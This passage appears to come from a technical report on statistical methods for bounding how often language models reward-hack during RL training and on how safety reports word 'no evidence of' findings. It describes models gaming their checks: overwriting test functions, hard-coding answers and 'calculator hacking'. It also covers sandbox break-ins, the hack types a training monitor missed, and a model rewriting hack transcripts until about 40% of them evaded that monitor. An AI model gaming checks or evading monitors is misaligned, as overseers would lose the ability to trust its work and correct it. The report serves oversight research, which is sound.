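| 0.01% | 0.005 points | 495,000 | 685,000 |

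The number of transcripts needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the margin. If the baseline rate is ten times lower, the variance falls about tenfold, but the margin also falls tenfold and its square a hundredfold, so the developer needs about ten times as many transcripts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, the developer would have to read nearly every transcript from two runs of 51,200 episodes.

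With a fixed margin and a very low baseline rate, comparing the new run to the baseline is unnecessary. If 598 independent episodes from the new run contain no hacks, we can be 95% confident that its hack rate is below 0.5%, and therefore less than 0.5 percentage points above any baseline rate.

If nobody set a margin in advance, a researcher can still calculate the smallest margin the data would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these figures exclusion bounds. An exclusion bound rules out larger differences but does not establish equivalence, because a margin chosen after seeing the data can always be made wide enough to pass. Margins set in advance seem to be rare in AI research. Amogh Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found no preset margin for any of them.

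### What drug regulators require

To decide whether a generic drug is as good as the established one, the FDA usually requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average absorption to lie between 80% and 125%. This is the two one-sided tests procedure with a relative margin.

In its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials, the FDA asks a new drug's sponsor to justify a margin before the trial, in two steps. The sponsor first uses past trials to estimate, usually cautiously, how much the established drug improves on a placebo. The margin cannot exceed this effect, since otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. The sponsor then decides how much of the effect patients could acceptably lose, which normally makes the margin smaller. The FDA also generally wants a 97.5% upper bound instead of a 95% one, which would raise the 4,900 episodes in the earlier example to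 about 6,200.

The first step provides little protection against reward hacking. If closing a loophole lowers the hack rate from 79% to zero, as in the benchmark below, a margin that preserves half the effect would allow hacking in about 40% of episodes. The margin therefore depends almost entirely on the second step, a judgement about how much hacking is tolerable.

Regulators also worry that two drugs may have similar results because both are useless, so some trials include a placebo group to check that they can distinguish an effective drug from a useless one. The equivalent for reward hacking is a positive control, a run with an open loophole and no protection. If the model doesn't hack in that run either, the training may have been too short or the detector too weak.

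Standards can also slip over repeated comparisons, a problem drug researchers call biocreep. If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor and allows an increase of half a percentage point each time, the hack rate could rise by five points over ten versions without any version exceeding the margin. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this.

The baseline can also change during training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied whether models that learn to hack also misbehave in other ways, and trained comparison models with the hacks disabled. In one setting, the seven-billion-parameter comparison model drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the increase in the hacking models less clearly significant. In an equivalence test, a drifting baseline would make a bad run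 look acceptable.

### An open benchmark of protections against hacking

The four-billion-parameter model that learned to overwrite `run_tests()` comes from *Steering RL Training*, an open benchmark that Wong, Engels and Nanda published in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems for 200 steps of 256 episodes each. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of episodes. After training with the loophole, it hacked in about 79% of episodes on 113 test problems, and in another 14% it overwrote the test even though its solution was correct. After the baseline run, which used the same training without the loophole, it hacked in about 0% of test episodes.

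The benchmark compares three kinds of protection:

- A penalty lowers the reward of each episode that a monitor flags as a hack.
- Screening leaves flagged episodes out of the training update.
- Inoculation prompting encourages hacking in the prompt during training and removes that prompt for the test, in the hope that the model won't hack without it.

The monitors for the first two were the true labels, those labels with random errors that lowered their accuracy to 90% or 70%, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and another language model as a judge.

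Each setting had three training runs, and each trained model answered every test problem ten times. The researchers averaged the 30 scores for each problem and compared these averages with the baseline in a paired t-test at the 0.01 significance level. They counted a protection as successful if hacking was not significantly higher than in the baseline and coding performance was not significantly lower. A later workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, describes its best protections as working "without significant increase in reward hacking behavior".

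### The benchmark as an equivalence question

The probe with a penalty had one of the best results, with 0% hacking and no run in which hacking took over. Because the benchmark set no margin, the data can only provide an exclusion bound. If 0% means no hacks at all, that bound depends on what the claim is about.

| Claim | Independent observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hack rate of these three models on these problems | 3,390 episodes | 0.09% |
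| Share of similar problems on which these models hack | 113 problems | 2.6% |
| Share of new runs with this protection that end in hacking | 3 runs | 63% |

Because the baseline rate cannot be below zero, each bound also limits how much worse than the baseline the protected models or runs could be. The evidence that these three models are about as clean as the baseline is therefore strong for the tested problems and fairly good for similar ones. The evidence that the method will produce a clean model next time is very weak.

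The result for screening with the true labels is less clear. The models hacked in 0.9% of test episodes, or about 31 of 3,390. If the baseline models never hacked and the episodes were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from 0.6 to 1.2 points. The models would then pass a two-point margin but fail a half-point one. A claim about screening as a method also depends on how the hacks were spread over the runs. If all 31 came from one run, the three rates would be 2.7%, 0% and 0%, and the upper bound of a t-interval for the average would be 3.5%, above both margins.

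In one case, a non-significant result would clearly have been misleading. With a penalty based on labels that were 90% accurate, hacking took over in one of three runs, and the average hack rate was 15%. If the other two runs had almost no hacking, the rates were about 45%, 0% and 0%. A t-test on these three numbers gives a p-value of 0.21, so a penalty that failed in one of three runs would pass the rule "not significantly higher than the baseline". The benchmark's own test, which averages over runs and compares problems, is much more likely to detect such an increase. But its p-value reflects variation between problems, so it does not show what would happen in new runs.

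### Why the run is the unit of replication

All the episodes from a trained model share that model's training history. In most of the benchmark's runs, hacking either stayed negligible or rose to between 40% and 60%. The outcome could depend on a few early hacks that the monitor missed.

Testing the same models on more problems helps little, as the design effect shows. If a third of runs end with a hack rate of 45% and the rest at zero, the correlation between episodes from the same run is about 0.35. The 3,390 test episodes from three runs then provide about as much information about the method as eight or nine independent episodes would.

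Three runs per arm can establish very little about a method. If all three unprotected runs end in hacking and all three protected runs stay clean, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. This is the clearest possible result, so no result could reach the benchmark's 0.01 level. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 20% of runs end in hacking, a developer needs 14 runs, all of them clean.

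The evidence for comparing protections is weaker still. The benchmark paper concludes that penalties outperformed screening at preventing hacking. Hacking rose above 20% in one of 15 runs with a penalty and four of 15 with screening. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to penalties would occur about one time in six. The paper also stresses that results varied widely between runs and that a single run would often have led to wrong conclusions.

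Wong, Engels and Nanda's follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), used ten runs per setting and made the share of runs that ended in hacking a main outcome. In the original benchmark, hacking stayed at or below 20% in all three runs with a judge and a penalty. In the follow-up, most runs with a basic version of that protection ended in hacking. Chance may not explain the difference, because the follow-up used a different judge and trained for twice as many steps, but the three clean runs did not establish that the approach was reliable.

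Even ten runs per setting leave considerable uncertainty. Wong and colleagues report that, without a monitor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on easier ones. The difference is suggestive (two-sided p = 0.09, Fisher's exact test) and fits their finding that hacking also began later on the easier problems.

A few runs can be enough when the outcome varies less between them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming tasks with two sets of tests. One set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong solutions, while the other had about 105. Zhang wanted to know whether training on the weaker set reduced the models' success on new tasks. Before collecting any data, Zhang set a non-inferiority margin of 1.5 percentage points and chose the training run as the unit of inference.

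After five runs per arm, the models trained on the stronger tests were 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, so the weaker tests passed. Chuyifei Zhang notes that five runs could not reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, and that the result does not cover longer training or larger models. The comparison also measured success on new tasks, not hacking. The models trained on the weaker tests had earned 8.4 points more reward in training, partly from wrong solutions, so two runs can be equivalent on one measure and differ widely on another.

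Repeated measurements of one system do not count as separate training runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses three runs and a five-point margin to support an equivalence claim about language models, but cautions that the runs differ only through random variation on the server and are not independent samples. Such runs can agree very closely, which narrows the interval but provides no evidence about a newly trained model.

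### When a run cannot be repeated

Developers can reply that these standards are impossible to meet for the largest models. A run in the Qwen3-4B benchmark took about three hours on four processors, and runs with a probe cost about $60 each, so the 59 clean runs required for a 5% bound would cost about $3,500. A frontier run can take months and use a large share of a company's computing power, and nobody will repeat it 14 times to test a protection against reward hacking.

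The reply is sound if the developer claims something only about the run that took place. Users receive the model from that run, so how often the same method would have failed doesn't matter to them. The developer can compare that run's episodes with a baseline's and set a margin for the difference without repeating either run. The conclusion then covers only those two runs. The developer can't attribute a difference between them to the protection, because two runs with the same settings might have differed as much.

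The reply doesn't justify a claim that the method prevents hacking, or that the next run will be clean because this one was. To support such claims, a developer can repeat smaller runs many times and assume that the results carry over to the large one. The developer can also start several short continuations from one checkpoint of the large run with different random seeds. These use the real model and environments, but they share everything that happened before the checkpoint, so they can't show how often a run would have gone wrong earlier. A developer also accumulates a record of full-scale runs over time, but it will be short, and it supports a claim about the method only if the method has stayed much the same.

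## Estimating rates too low to observe

All the methods so far count hacks in a sample, so the number of trials they need grows as one over the rate. Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem decades ago. Suppose an aircraft's control software must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

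Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at such levels. They also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults found and fixed during development, still require too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program helps only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can check that assumption for failures too rare to observe. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that science can justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

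Researchers have since developed methods for language models that need far fewer trials, but each replaces the missing trials with an assumption. Reward hacks may be rare because few tasks offer a loophole or because the model seldom exploits the loopholes it encounters. The reason matters because a method that reveals a model's rare choices on a given task does not find loopholes in tasks that nobody has sampled.

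### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a query can be risky even if the model's answer to it was harmless. If the developer samples many answers to the same query, a small share of them may show the unwanted behaviour. That share is the query's elicitation probability. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment:

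1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is nearly linear in the upper tail.

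Suppose a developer tests 1,000 tasks and finds that the model's probability of hacking, p, is at least 0.01% on the worst 1% of tasks and at least 0.1% on the worst 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If this trend continues, −ln p is multiplied by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in the number of tasks. The worst task in 100,000 should then have a hack probability of about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%.

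Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

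The method was more accurate for misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions, such as choosing to gain power or avoid being shut down, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself. The forecasts extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because the researchers needed to measure the true values. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they did not study deployment queries that differ in kind from those in the test.

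Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where this kind of forecast consistently fails. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

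Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions: that the tail stays straight up to the deployment scale, and that the test contains the kinds of query that will score highest. If a dangerous kind is missing from the test, the line reflects only the other queries, and the forecast is too low. They demonstrate this with prompts that try to extract a secret password from a model. The most effective kind made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of containing none of that kind, while a deployment of 891 prompts would have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

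Loopholes create the same problem. Suppose one environment in 5,000 lets the model overwrite the scoring script. A test of 1,000 environments has an 82% chance of including none of these, while a training run with 50,000 environments contains about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores provide no information about the loophole, however well the line fits them.

Elicitation probabilities are also harder to measure for hacks than for harmful answers. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A hack has no standard wording, so a developer would have to run each task many times. Measuring a probability of 0.01% directly takes tens of thousands of episodes per task.

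### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the developer runs a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves much more often than the model under study. Each episode then receives a weight that corrects for the difference. The estimated hack rate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

where hᵢ is 1 if transcript yᵢ contains a hack and 0 otherwise. P(yᵢ) is the probability that the model under study would produce that transcript, and Q(yᵢ) is the probability that the proposal would. With access to both models, a developer can calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

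Suppose a model hacks in 0.01% of episodes on some task, and does so in two ways. The table compares two proposals, assuming for simplicity that hacks of the same kind have equal weight.

| | Hard-coded answers | Altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the model under study | 0.002% | 0.008% |
| Rate in proposal 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Weight of each hack from proposal 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Rate in proposal 2 | 50% | 0.001% |
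| Weight of each hack from proposal 2 | 0.00004 | 8 |

With proposal 1, about 50 of 100 episodes contain a hack, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 0.01%. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Direct sampling would take about a million episodes to reach the same precision.

With proposal 2, about 50 of 100 episodes again contain a hack, but almost certainly all of them are hard-coded answers. The estimate is then 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. The developer has no warning of this error, because the 50 weights are identical and the calculated standard error is small. In about one in a thousand such experiments, an altered test appears, and its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 8%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many experiments is correct, but nearly every single experiment underestimates the rate. The estimate's true variance is 6.4 times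 that of direct sampling.

The method therefore assumes that the proposal raises the probability of every important kind of hack by roughly the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the observed weights cannot verify this assumption, since they provide no information about kinds of failure that never appeared.

A common precaution is to draw some episodes, say a tenth, from the original model. No weight can then exceed ten, so the estimate has at most about ten times the variance of direct sampling. But the altered tests in the example would still appear only about once in 59,000 episodes.

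### Savings in practice

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created proposals by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Their vector made harmful answers more likely. They tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts, so asking once missed most of the requests it sometimes complied with. Importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many.

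The comparison is weaker for the rarest behaviour. A request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 samples has a 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so it hardly tests an estimate near 0.01%. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so the comparison does not check their much lower estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request raised the estimate to 0.15%. If hacking is as sensitive to wording, an exact estimate for one version of a task is weak evidence of how the model will behave when a user describes the task differently.

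Importance sampling can also apply to the choice of task. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how often models fail at simple maths problems built from templates in which the names and numbers vary. Failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of a 20-billion-parameter model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The algorithm samples problems, finds the values that failures have in common, samples those values more often and repeats. At best, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. It estimated failure rates between about 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of around 1% of the rate.

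Hacks also cluster, so a developer could use this approach to learn which features of an environment, such as writable scoring code or leftover files, are associated with hacking. But the algorithm needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that had too few. The "five nines" in the title means one failure in 100,000, which is rarer than the rates for which they report this precision. A developer who has seen no hacks has no examples to start the search from, and the search cannot find a loophole that depends on a feature outside the template.

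Yang and colleagues' method needs no examples of the failure. It adjusts the model's weights to raise a substitute score that is easy to compute, such as the probability of a command that the failure requires. In tests on two small models and more than 300 events with known probabilities, the method worked for rates as low as one in a billion. In one group of events, defined by whether particular tokens appeared in the output, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for the rarest events. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of its estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. For reward hacking, the hacks that the method can find would depend on the substitute score. A score based on editing test files, for example, would direct the search away from hard-coded answers.

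If no suitable proposal exists, a developer can approach a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for extremely long or repetitive answers. They sample prompts, keep those with the longest answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth, four stages reach an event with a probability of 0.01%. The method can need as few as 200 evaluations, but it requires a score that rises gradually towards the failure, as answer length does. A hack may have no intermediate stages, and METR's monitors rarely gave intermediate suspicion scores. The resulting probabilities also refer to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities do not estimate rates in actual use.

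### Long transcripts and false alarms

Most of these experiments used short answers, while an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens. A transcript's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities at each token, so small differences between the models accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 100 tokens, the effective sample size, meaning the number of ordinary samples that would be equally informative, is about 78% of the number of weighted samples. It falls to 8% at 1,000 tokens and to about one part in 70 billion at 10,000.

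Angell and colleagues limit this problem by switching back to the original model after the first part of the answer. That works if the model decides early whether to misbehave, but agents often start hacking late. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played sequences of text games with a planted exploit. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before first using the exploit, then almost always used it again. A proposal that affects only the start of a transcript would probably raise the rate of these late hacks very little.

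Detector errors also have a larger effect than in direct sampling. In the example with proposal 1, half the episodes are honest, and each has a weight of about 2 because honest episodes are twice as common in the model under study. If the detector wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by 2/100, or two percentage points, although the true hack rate is 0.01%. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would cause this in about one experiment in twenty. A person should therefore review every flag, or at least those on episodes with large weights.

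Missed hacks are harder to correct for. If the detector cannot recognise some kind of hack, the estimate leaves it out, however often the proposal produces it. Extreme-value forecasts have a similar weakness because they depend on the ten highest scores, which may belong to the tasks that the detector misjudges most often.

### Extrapolating from a deliberately worsened model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, use no weights. They start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. They create intermediate models by mixing the two models' scores for each possible next token. A parameter α sets the mix, from 0 for the modified model to 1 for the original.

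For each harmful request, they start near the original model and lower α in steps of 0.05, with ten attempts at each step, until the model complies at least half the time. They then work back towards the original with up to 100 attempts per step and stop when the model no longer complies. The logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in α when the rate is below 50%, so they extend the line to α = 1.

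Suppose the compliance rate is 30% at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each increase of 0.2 in α, the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 0.03%. The extrapolation magnifies sampling error. If the 3% comes from three cases in 100 attempts, its 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if the 30% is exact, the forecast could be anywhere from about 0.0003% to 0.7%. Measuring the rate at more values of α narrows this range.

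The reported saving of up to 30 times refers to how well the method ranks requests. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether the method could tell which of them the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Estimates that were all ten times too high would have received the same score. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but only a simple version that used the worsened model directly as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to reduce variance.

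The method assumes that the straight line continues to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri describe this as an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere, and a commenter on the post gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose the original model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the worsened model only ever uses "numbskull". As α approaches 1, the trend follows the rate of "numbskull", so the forecast is about a tenth of the true rate.

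A developer studying reward hacking could use the worsened model from an earlier run in which hacking took over. If that model had learned to overwrite `run_tests()`, the trend would show how rare this hack is in the new model, but not whether the new model copies solutions from leftover files. Using several worsened models that had learned different hacks would cover more kinds of hack, but only known ones.

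### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

All of these methods produce estimates that are accurate only if their assumptions hold. The Clopper-Pearson bound from a clean random sample requires independent trials and a reliable detector, but no assumption about how the model behaves. An estimate of one in a million therefore cannot replace an upper bound of one in a million, even when the estimate has a narrow interval.

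*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove, with certainty, a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. It treats all the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. The algorithm follows the branches that look most likely to lead to a harmful answer and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so a poor search makes the bound less useful but doesn't invalidate it.

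For one prompt to a three-billion-parameter model, the algorithm proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least six in ten million after generating 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9%, about 80,000 times the lower bound. The lower bound proves that harm is possible, but a negative claim depends on the upper bound, which the algorithm did not improve.

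A guaranteed upper bound would have to count every unexplored branch as harmful. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model satisfies a safety property for a given prompt, also without sampling. This kind of search has a basic problem with long transcripts. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99% at each of 10,000 steps, the most likely transcript has a probability of about 10^-44. Exploring a billion transcripts would still leave almost all the probability unexplored, so the upper bound would remain at essentially 100%.

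The proof by Nazeri and colleagues also requires that an answer, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues. This condition holds if a hack is defined as an act, such as altering a test file, because nothing the model does later changes whether the act occurred. It does not hold if the act counts as a hack only when it earns reward, because the reward depends on the rest of the episode.

The same commenter suggested a method that would give a lower bound on the hacking rate without exploring the tree. The developer mixes the original model with a worsened one, but limits how much more likely the mixture can make each token than the original does. If the limits multiply to at most 1,000 over the whole transcript, no behaviour can become more than 1,000 times as likely. A hack that appears in 1% of the mixture's episodes must then occur in at least 0.001% of the original model's. This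 method too could refute a claim that a model never hacks, but could not support one.

### Evidence on reward hacking itself

None of the experiments on these methods measured reward hacking in an agent. They covered harmful or offensive answers, invented facts, flattery, leaked passwords, errors in arithmetic and overlong output. The closest is a second experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, in which a simple agent crosses a grid and must avoid traps it can see. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and a test of 96 layouts usually included no such layout.

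These methods estimate the behaviour of a fixed model, but a training run changes the model, and none of the experiments addressed this difficulty. Suppose a developer correctly estimates that the starting model hacks once in a million episodes. If each training step multiplies the odds by 1.1, as in the earlier example, the rate reaches 1% after 97 steps. The estimate can still help predict which loopholes the model will find during a run, but it is not a forecast of the hack rate during that run.

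OpenAI has tested a more direct forecast on a form of reward hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. This is ordinary sampling with realistic prompts, so it cannot estimate very low rates. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, roughly the upper bound on the rate after 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour.

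Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast would have led a developer to expect a rate below the detection threshold, but the true rate was about twelve times that threshold.

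Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the tools. They found this by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and comparing the resulting rate with the actual one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Reward hacking often depends on details of tools and scoring code, so a small mismatch can remove the opportunity to hack, and neither importance sampling nor extrapolation would restore it.

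A developer can make a similar check before trusting any of these methods. In a run where hacking eventually became common, an early checkpoint might hack in 0.01% of episodes, a rate the developer can measure directly with 100,000 episodes. The developer can then apply the method to 1,000 episodes from the same checkpoint and compare the two estimates. Agreement would support using the method for similar hacks at somewhat lower rates, but not for kinds of hack that never occurred in the run.

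## How safety reports state "no evidence of" findings

When developers search for reward hacking and find none, they often report this in a single sentence of a published safety document, with a phrase such as "we did not observe" or "we found no evidence of", and omit the sample size and detector accuracy. A reader needs both to calculate an upper bound on the rate of reward hacking.

### Four kinds of wording

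Negative findings differ in how much they assert and in how easily an outsider can check them.

- "We observed no instance" gives the outcome of a search. It is true if nobody involved saw a case, even if they examined only ten transcripts.
- "We found no evidence" also gives the outcome of a search, but it covers indirect signs as well as clear cases. Its value depends on which signs people looked for.
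- "The rate is low" is a statement about a whole population of episodes, including those nobody examined. It needs a number, because a rate of 0.1% could be low for a released model and dangerously high for the start of a training run.
- "Hacking is unlikely" gives the authors' judgement after they have weighed all their evidence. It is the broadest of these statements and the hardest to check, because a single hack does not refute it.

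A developer's statement that it observed or found no reward hacking can support claim A or B only if the search was powerful enough. The 95% upper bound on the hack rate is 26% after ten clean transcripts and 0.06% after 5,000. The developer could report both results with the same sentence.

Adjectives can matter as much as the verb. If reviewers found 300 doubtful cases but no clear ones, they could truthfully report "no clear instances". A developer who used Claude Opus 5 to judge the Incident-Arena attempts could likewise report no exploits, even though the model flagged about one attempt in seven as suspicious.

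### Negative findings in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic has published several documents with negative findings about its models. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would take seriously harmful actions on its own, and describes how Anthropic monitored the model's training. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar assessment for later models. Other findings come from Anthropic's August account of its security work and its September assessment of the four cybersecurity incidents.

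Most of these findings concern misbehaviour other than reward hacking, so in the table, claim A means no transcript in the stated set contained the misbehaviour, and claim C means the trained model will rarely show it in new situations.

| Finding | Wording | Number given with it | Claim | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or very surprising actions in Mythos Preview's training | No "clear instances" | None | A | Unknown |
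| Training environments that reward power-seeking | "did not find any" that scored highly | None | A | Unknown |
| Models breaking out of Anthropic's sandbox in evaluations | "found no examples" | None | A | Unknown |
| Further break-ins to outside systems | "no other cases of similar or worse severity" | 481 million transcripts | A | Four missed incidents |
| Attempts to evade oversight during the known break-ins | "no evidence" | Seven runs | A, for those runs | 35% of similar runs |
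| Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that nobody has noticed | "very unlikely" | None | C | Not applicable |

The finding about deceptive actions covers only actions "not roughly oriented toward solving the task at hand". A reward hack is usually an attempt to complete the task, or at least to pass its checks, so the finding leaves out most reward hacking. Anthropic reports that it did observe some reward hacking in Mythos Preview's training, of a kind it had seen in earlier runs, so Claim A is false for reward hacking in that training.

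Anthropic concludes that it has "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects of this hacking, but it gives no rate, so the conclusion cannot support claim B. Anthropic does calculate such rates in other cases, such as 0.025% for the most serious rationalising by Mythos 5.

The finding about power-seeking comes from a check of the environments themselves. Anthropic scored each environment on whether it rewarded real-world goals beyond the task, and on whether gaining power or resources would help a model earn reward. None scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring environments found nothing concerning. Reading the highest scorers makes sense when time is limited, but it cannot show how often the scoring gives a low score to an environment that rewards power-seeking. If Anthropic had planted 30 such environments and all 30 had scored highly, it could have stated with 95% confidence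 that the check catches at least 90% of environments like them.

In a separate check, Anthropic looks for reward hacks before training starts. It found and fixed many problems this way, but it has not measured how well the check works, and it knows that some flawed environments got through.

The finding about sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run during tests, applies only to evaluations that Anthropic ran in its own sandbox tooling. This restriction may matter a lot, because an outside partner built all the evaluations that led to the four break-ins. Models also exploited misconfigurations in the sandboxes, but Anthropic did not count this as breaking the boundary because it compromised no outside system.

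An exact count can leave questions open. In a follow-up letter about Anthropic's first search for break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no incidents beyond the three it had found. Anthropic could not have correctly affirmed this, because the search had missed a fourth incident.

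Anthropic's September assessment reports that the rate of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task, "did not increase over training". Anthropic takes this to suggest that its environments do not directly reward such reasoning. Like claim D, this finding compares two rates, so a small sample could easily miss a rise. Detecting an increase from 2% to 3% with 80% power takes about 3,000 episodes from each stage of training, even with a perfect detector. The comparison also requires the detector's sensitivity to stay constant as the model changes.

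### Testing the monitor on known reward hacks

To test its monitoring of Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic ran a key component of the monitoring system on a set of realistic reward hacks and on datasets that earlier researchers had used to make models broadly misaligned. The component reliably detected all the datasets. It also detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them as a severe issue if they had emerged in training.

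The company lists at least five hacks that the monitor missed or did not detect reliably, so a detection rate of 90% would imply a set of about 50 hacks or more. If the monitor caught 45 of 50, the 95% interval for the rate is 78% to 97%.

The formula for a bound needs the monitor's sensitivity for single transcripts, which this rate does not measure. Suppose the monitor flags a certain hack in 30% of the transcripts that contain it, and that this is often enough for the hack to count as detected. If the hack occurs 1,000 times in a run, the monitor will flag it about 300 times, but if it occurs five times, there is a 17% chance (0.7^5) that the monitor never flags it. The test is therefore good evidence that the monitor would expose a common hack, but much weaker evidence that it would expose a rare one.

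The misses also had something in common. Several involved work that looked acceptable on the surface:

- In some hacks, the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or looked for tasks that offered "free points".
- In one, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.
- In one, it tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classed as inefficient tool use.
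- In one, the training prompt had described the hack as permissible, as part of inoculation prompting, and the monitor accepted this.

A clean result from this monitor is weak evidence that such hacks are absent, and repairing environments makes it weaker in one respect. If Anthropic fixes every environment in which the monitor flags a hack, the remaining hacks will mostly be kinds the monitor misses, so the number of flags can fall to zero while those hacks continue.

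Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts in which the monitor reliably detected hacks, to make the hacks harder to detect. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor, so they get no such feedback during training.

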